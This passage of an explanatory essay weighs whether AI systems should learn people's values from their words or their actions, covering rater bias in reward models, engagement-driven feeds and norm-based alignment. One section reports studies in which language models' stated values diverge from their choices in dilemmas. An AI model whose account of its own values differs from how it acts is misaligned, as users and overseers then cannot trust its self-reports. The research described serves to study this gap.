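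People also need a way to bind one another to contribute. Suppose 100 million people can each promise to pay a dollar if at least 90 per cent of them sign, and each would get a benefit worth $900 if the deal succeeded. Forethought calculates that the deal would succeed only about once in 100,000 tries, because everyone would rather let the others pay. People might also change their own values so that nobody could ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax people, combined with a wide distribution of power. It also suggests that some people might contribute because they see their own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose, but this depends on a disputed theory of rational decisions.

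### Dai's rival explanation

Dai doubted that a failure to coordinate explains why people give so little. If voters badly wanted to end poverty, he argued, their governments would have made binding agreements about foreign aid, as they have about other shared problems. The aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income isn't binding, and rich countries were giving a smaller share than in 1960. If coordination were the problem, he also expected large countries to give a larger share, because they can do more by themselves, but the most generous countries on his list were the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden.

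Christiano replied that governments rarely manage to coordinate on anything, so a lack of agreements is weak evidence that people don't care. He thought the prediction about large countries followed from a simpler theory, in which countries give aid purely for its effects, rather than from his own view of moral norms. But he agreed that Americans don't want to spend much on aid.

Dai prefers his own model, described earlier, in which social reward sets the budget for each moral concern. In that model, Anna would give the same amount to charities that fight poverty even if they became ten times as effective. Some evidence supports this. Dean Karlan and John List reported in 2007 that people gave more to a charity when another donor matched their gifts, but that matching each dollar with three worked no better than matching it with one.

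A budget like this can also come from bargaining within one person. Suppose one part of Anna cares only about herself, another cares only about strangers, and they divide her income by a version of Nash's rule in which the selfish part has 97 per cent of the bargaining power. The unselfish part gets 3 per cent of the money, whatever charity costs. If charity becomes more effective, the good that each possible division does for strangers grows by the same factor, so neither part has a reason to prefer a different division. Forethought accepts that a binding agreement would not increase spending on shared goods if people's preferences worked this way. Strangers would then get 3 per cent of the galaxies, which is far more than anyone gives today but much less than Christiano's argument allows for.

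A secret vote on a binding scheme could help test the two explanations. If Christiano is right about Anna, she should vote for it, and more readily when the money would do more good. Dai once suggested that people campaign for the poor in public and vote their real values in private, though he soon withdrew the idea. Even a secret vote would be imperfect evidence, because a selfish person could vote for the tax to feel generous, knowing that one vote among millions almost never decides whether they have to pay it.

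### Harsanyi's two sets of preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi gives another reason why people's moral statements and conduct might differ without anyone lying. He thinks everyone has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and give more weight to oneself, one's family and friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, and they guide a person's thinking only in the "possibly very rare" moments when she makes herself take an impartial view.

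To find her moral preferences, Anna can ask which of two societies she would rather live in if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. She would choose the one with the donors' scheme, because she might turn out to be poor. So when she says that people ought to give, she may be reporting her moral preferences accurately, while her not giving reflects her personal ones. Harsanyi doesn't count a statement as a moral judgment if the speaker's own interests have unduly influenced it, which would disqualify many of the self-serving opinions about fairness that experimenters have recorded.

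An AI designed on Harsanyi's principles would add up everyone's personal preferences with equal weights. It would adopt the donors' scheme even if every donor's w were zero, because the poor would gain 100 units for each unit the donors lost. Selfish preferences can therefore produce an impartial result if the AI serves everybody equally. Barnett would presumably reply that the donors own the AI and would not buy one that serves everybody equally.

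Harsanyi proves that if people's preferences are rational in a standard sense, and moral preferences follow personal ones whenever nobody objects, then moral preferences must be a weighted sum of personal ones. The weights are equal if we treat people symmetrically. But the sum only makes sense if we can measure Anna's gains and Ben's on the same scale. Harsanyi thinks we do this by imagining ourselves in another person's place, assuming that people with the same tastes and background would feel much the same. He concedes that nobody can test this assumption directly. Nash's bargaining rule doesn't need it, because the rule picks the outcome with the largest product of people's scores, and multiplying all of Anna's scores by ten doesn't change which outcome that is.

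In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi also leaves out of the sum any preferences that rest on self-deception, as when someone pretends to like what is fashionable and eventually convinces himself that he does. If Anna's concern for the poor is like this, it wouldn't count. More controversially, he would exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because morality makes us all members of one community, and the part of a person that wishes others harm has no claim to be heard in it. This would protect Xavier. A simple sum would favour having the AI punish him, because his 99 enemies would gain 9.9 units between them and he would lose only 0.99.

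It is hard to say which preferences are antisocial. Anna's wish to be more admired than her friends can come true only if they are less admired. If Storr is right about how much people want status, excluding such wishes would remove a large part of what people want, while including them would have the AI help some people gain status at others' expense. Resentment of cheats is hostile too, but it can help people cooperate. Excluding antisocial preferences is also a moral judgment, and Harsanyi would exclude them even if most people were malicious, so an AI that followed his rule would no longer simply be doing what people want.

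Heath (1988) argues that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own most basic ethical principles, and that it has disturbing implications for individual liberty. Liberty would be at risk if officials, or an AI, decided which of a person's wants are real and decent enough to count.

Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s to counting any preferences about what other people should have, including kind ones, because they let some people count more than once. Suppose Anna has nine friends who each give her good a weight of 0.1, and Martin has none. A unit of good for Anna then adds 1.9 to the total, compared with 1 for Martin. Harsanyi later came to agree that such preferences should be left out. An AI that followed this rule wouldn't need to know whether Anna's concern for strangers was sincere, because it would ignore her concern and count the strangers' own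 wants. But if it didn't count the wants of animals or of the characters in someone's private utopia, other people's concern for them wouldn't count in their favour either.

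## Should AI systems learn from what people say or from what they do?

Language models learn mostly from what people say, while recommender systems, which pick the posts and videos people see online, learn mostly from what people do. People often say they don't want what these systems show them, and there is some evidence that they mean it. If moral talk hides what people want, we might instead expect a feed built on clicks to suit them better than one built on their stated wishes.

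### What language models learn from

Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, which includes a great deal of moral talk. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the next stage, which uses human raters, into three steps. Raters judge the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also write principles, have the model criticise and revise its own answers, and train it on the revisions.

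A rater gives nothing up by choosing the more generous answer. Suppose a user asks what to do with an inheritance, and one reply suggests giving a tenth to charity while the other suggests a long holiday. Like the methods described earlier, reward models commonly assume that people choose rationally apart from random noise. If 90 per cent of raters choose the charity reply, such a model infers a gap in value of 2.2 units between the two replies. But if a third of those raters chose it only because it looked better, only 60 per cent of all raters preferred it, and the gap should be 0.4. The model would overstate their preference more than fivefold.

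Which sources we should distrust depends on why moral talk misleads. If people are lying, public text is the worst source and anonymous ratings are better, since Anna has little reason to lie on a form nobody will connect with her. If she deceives herself, her anonymous ratings will mislead us as much as her public posts, and her choices are better evidence. An evolved tendency to moralise doesn't by itself discredit any of these sources. If approval has changed what people want, what they write is roughly accurate at the time, but a model trained on decades of text will mix the wants of many periods and communities.

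Written principles are often public, so a company may write nobler ones than its staff would live by. But if the company really trains its AI system on them, they are more than talk, because they affect what it sells.

### Do raters say what they think?

The evidence that raters give socially desirable answers is mostly indirect. *PACIFIC* (2026) had a language model infer users' personality traits, such as openness to new experiences. The model was right about 86 per cent of the time when it used their choices between answers, but only 55 per cent when it used their stated preferences. With stated preferences, it always recognised high scores on a trait but recognised low ones at most 40 per cent of the time. For example, it might fail to conclude that someone who likes routine is low in openness. The paper attributes this to training on raters' judgments, which may have taught the model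 to treat low scores as faults. This explanation is plausible, but the bias is in the model's judgments of users, so it tells us little about whether the raters were honest.

Raters may also have no preference to hide. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, made up preferences on the spot, or understood the same question differently. In two sets of ratings, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The signalling hypothesis assumes that Anna has a real preference behind her answer. If she had never thought about the matter, a more candid answer wouldn't be more informative.

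More raters would reduce random errors but not shared ones. If 1,000 raters each err at random by about 10 points, their average will typically be off by only 0.3 points. But if they all lean 5 points towards the respectable answer, their average will be off by 5 points however many raters there are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters' working conditions could cause shared errors and proposes ways to test for them, but presents this as a plausible hypothesis, not a finding.

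People also change what they do when they know a machine is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. According to their university, WashU, each of the five experiments had about 200 to 300 participants, and the payouts were between $1 and $6. Participants who thought they were training an AI refused unfair offers more often, even when this lost them money, and they continued to do so after the researchers told them the training had ended.

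These participants gave up real money, so they weren't just talking. But suppose Anna accepts an unfair offer of $2 on an ordinary day and refuses the same offer when she is training an AI. Her ordinary choice may better show what she wants for herself, while her refusal may better show how she wants the AI to behave.

### Do models' choices match their professed values?

Researchers have begun to compare the stated and revealed preferences of language models, as others do with people. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a model's stated preferences as the principles it gives in reply to general questions and its revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in detailed scenarios.

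*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared AI models' stated values with their choices by asking them to rank values and then to choose actions in risky dilemmas. The correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking implied by the choices was −0.12 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and −0.32 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 would mean reversed ones. The choices were more consistent than the statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude scored 0.76 for its choices across contexts and 0.55 for its statements across wordings of the question. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.63, respectively.

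Privacy ranked fourteenth in both models' stated values but first in their choices. This gap isn't a sign of hidden selfishness, because a hypocrite would rank privacy higher in stated values than in choices. Newer models have replaced both and may give different results.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports a case that looks more like hypocrisy. In a scenario about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power and then picked the action that expressed that value. The paper makes such comparisons across many countries and topics. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies how the size of the gap depends on the way researchers ask.

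A model's "revealed" preferences in these studies are still answers to questions. A model loses nothing by choosing the honest action in an imaginary dilemma, whereas Anna has less money after she gives to charity. A better test would be to observe what a model does when honesty makes a real task harder. For now, these studies give us good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own values, but little reason to think the models have inherited people's hypocrisy.

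### When more clicks mean less satisfaction

If talk is unreliable, AI systems could learn from what people do instead. Social media companies already do this on a huge scale. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people publish about 400 million posts a day on Twitter (now X), and each user reads a few hundred at most. The company chooses which posts to show each user mainly by predicting engagement, meaning actions such as liking, replying to or lingering on a post.

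Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how learning from what people do can fail even if a company wants only to make its users happy. In their example, you eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps at a party without meaning to. A host who concludes that you love crisps will refill the bowl, when you may have been hoping he would take it away. If you had finished the salad, he would have been right to bring more.

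In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Suppose Anna opens an app. Each post she sees is worth v on average to her considered side, and takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each post, there is a chance q that her considered side is still interested. There is also a chance p that the post hooks her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one without thinking. Once her considered side has had enough, she gets nothing more from the posts, but she can't leave until one fails to hook her. On average, the number of posts she sees is

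1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her satisfaction is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the posts she wanted to see, and the second covers those she sees only because she is hooked. If her expected satisfaction is below zero, she doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Chance that a post hooks her | Posts she sees | Her satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
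| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The length of Anna's visits alone doesn't show whether a company has made its posts more addictive or better. If the company makes its posts steadily more addictive, she stays longer and longer until she quits, and she gains nothing from her longest visits. But better posts could also have doubled the length of her visits. If no post hooks her and q rises to 0.9, she sees 10 posts and her satisfaction is 10.

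Addictive posts aren't always bad for Anna, because they may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v is 2 + 0.8p, so that posts become more valuable as they become harder to resist. Anna is then best off when p is 1/2, which gives her a satisfaction of 6. A company that maximises the length of her visits will raise p to about 0.9, and she will see nearly 14 posts and again gain nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues count only what Anna's considered side wants as her real preferences. Alexander would agree, while Caplan might say that she likes scrolling and is ashamed to admit it. But deleting the app is also behaviour, and it supports her considered side. If she stays away, that is evidence beyond talk, even if she announced publicly that she was leaving as a signal.

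The conflict between the two sides needn't involve morality, since Anna may, on reflection, want to get some sleep. So when people's words and clicks differ, we can't assume that their clicks reveal selfish values hidden by their words.

### A feed ranked by what people say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how much what people say they want differs from what they click on. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based system would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

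Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by about half a standard deviation, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents. Users liked the tweets in the engagement-based feed very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

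Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, and users said it made them happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side.

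Users asked to see less of their opponents, which suggests that many of them were being frank. If they had answered only to impress the researchers, they might have asked for fair-minded tweets from their opponents. They may still have been loyal to their own side partly for status, as Storr would expect, but that wouldn't make their answers false.

The third feed was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement-based system had chosen. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But other evidence suggests that stated wishes are useful. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that ranking posts partly by users' survey answers can make users more likely to stay. If those answers were just for show, they shouldn't help predict whether people come back.

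Online behavior also comes in different kinds. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values in 2024 and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. The table shows how closely users' own ranking of values matched the rankings implied by different posts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

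| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| They liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| They reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| They replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| The feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

In a second study, the last figure was slightly positive for Republicans but still negative for Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the system then shows these people more such posts. Only 6.8 per cent of the actions they recorded were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other actions were likes, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. The explanation still needs a direct test, because the engagement data came from just 961 actions by 149 people.

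So people's stated values match much of what they do. But other people can see what Anna reposts, so her reposts may be another form of moral talk. A system designed to learn what she wants should give more weight to choices she makes privately and on reflection, such as muting an account or asking to see less of something, and less to replies she writes in anger.

### Norms instead of preferences

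*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects, rather than aim to match anyone's preferences. People's preferences change, depend on context and often come from the people around them, so it may be unclear which ones to match. Under the paper's approach, for example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good general assistant should admit that it may not know what its user wants, leave hard choices to her, respect her deeper values and refuse to help her harm others.

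On this view, raters don't have to report their own preferences. Developers usually ask them whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and a rater can judge this well whatever she wants for herself. A driving examiner who speeds on his way home can still rightly fail a learner for speeding. Similarly, when Anna picks the reply that recommends charity, she may be right that it is good advice even if she would have taken the holiday. The fivefold error in the earlier example is an error only if we want to know what the raters would do with the money.

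Standards can also protect people who would lose out if preferences were simply counted. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that could produce copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would favour building it, while a negotiated standard could give the copyright holders a veto. The paper also warns that if most raters are insensitive to some kind of discrimination, a system trained on the majority view will almost certainly cause harm. It suggests giving more weight to raters from the groups most at risk.

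Selfish people can have reasons to agree on such standards. Suppose each of 100 drivers gains 1 unit by speeding and loses 0.05 units for every other driver who speeds. If they all speed, each ends up about 4 units worse off than if nobody did. They would all vote for a speed limit even if none of them cared about the others, and a car that obeyed it would serve them. In cases like this, it doesn't matter whether the signalling hypothesis is true.

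The choice between learning from words and learning from actions matters more when a community publicly supports a rule that its members privately dislike, as British gentlemen did with duelling. Suppose everyone in a town praises a ban on alcohol and nearly everyone drinks at home. An AI system that learned the town's norms from what people say would adopt the ban. If it also enforced the ban, people would lose the privacy that had made the rule bearable. A secret ballot could reveal that people were lying about the ban, but it would be less useful if they had convinced themselves they supported it.

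The paper suggests that when people can't reach an agreement, AI systems could follow the norms they would have agreed to. But to work out what Anna would have agreed to, we need to know what she wants, including how much of her own good she would give up for strangers. If we took her word for it, we might greatly overestimate the tax she would have agreed to. An assistant also has to learn its user's preferences to help her, as the paper acknowledges, so we still have to work out what she wants from what she says and does.

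Norms also need someone to set and enforce them. Developers now choose the raters, write their instructions and decide which principles to train on. The paper calls for democratic institutions with real authority over AI systems, and predicts that cooperation will last because well-designed norms ensure that people lose by backing out. That loss depends on people needing one another. A company or government with far more powerful AI than anyone else's might lose little by breaking an agreement, and animals and future generations can't threaten to withdraw from one. Their protection would depend on whether those in power sincerely cared about them, or at least about keeping their word.
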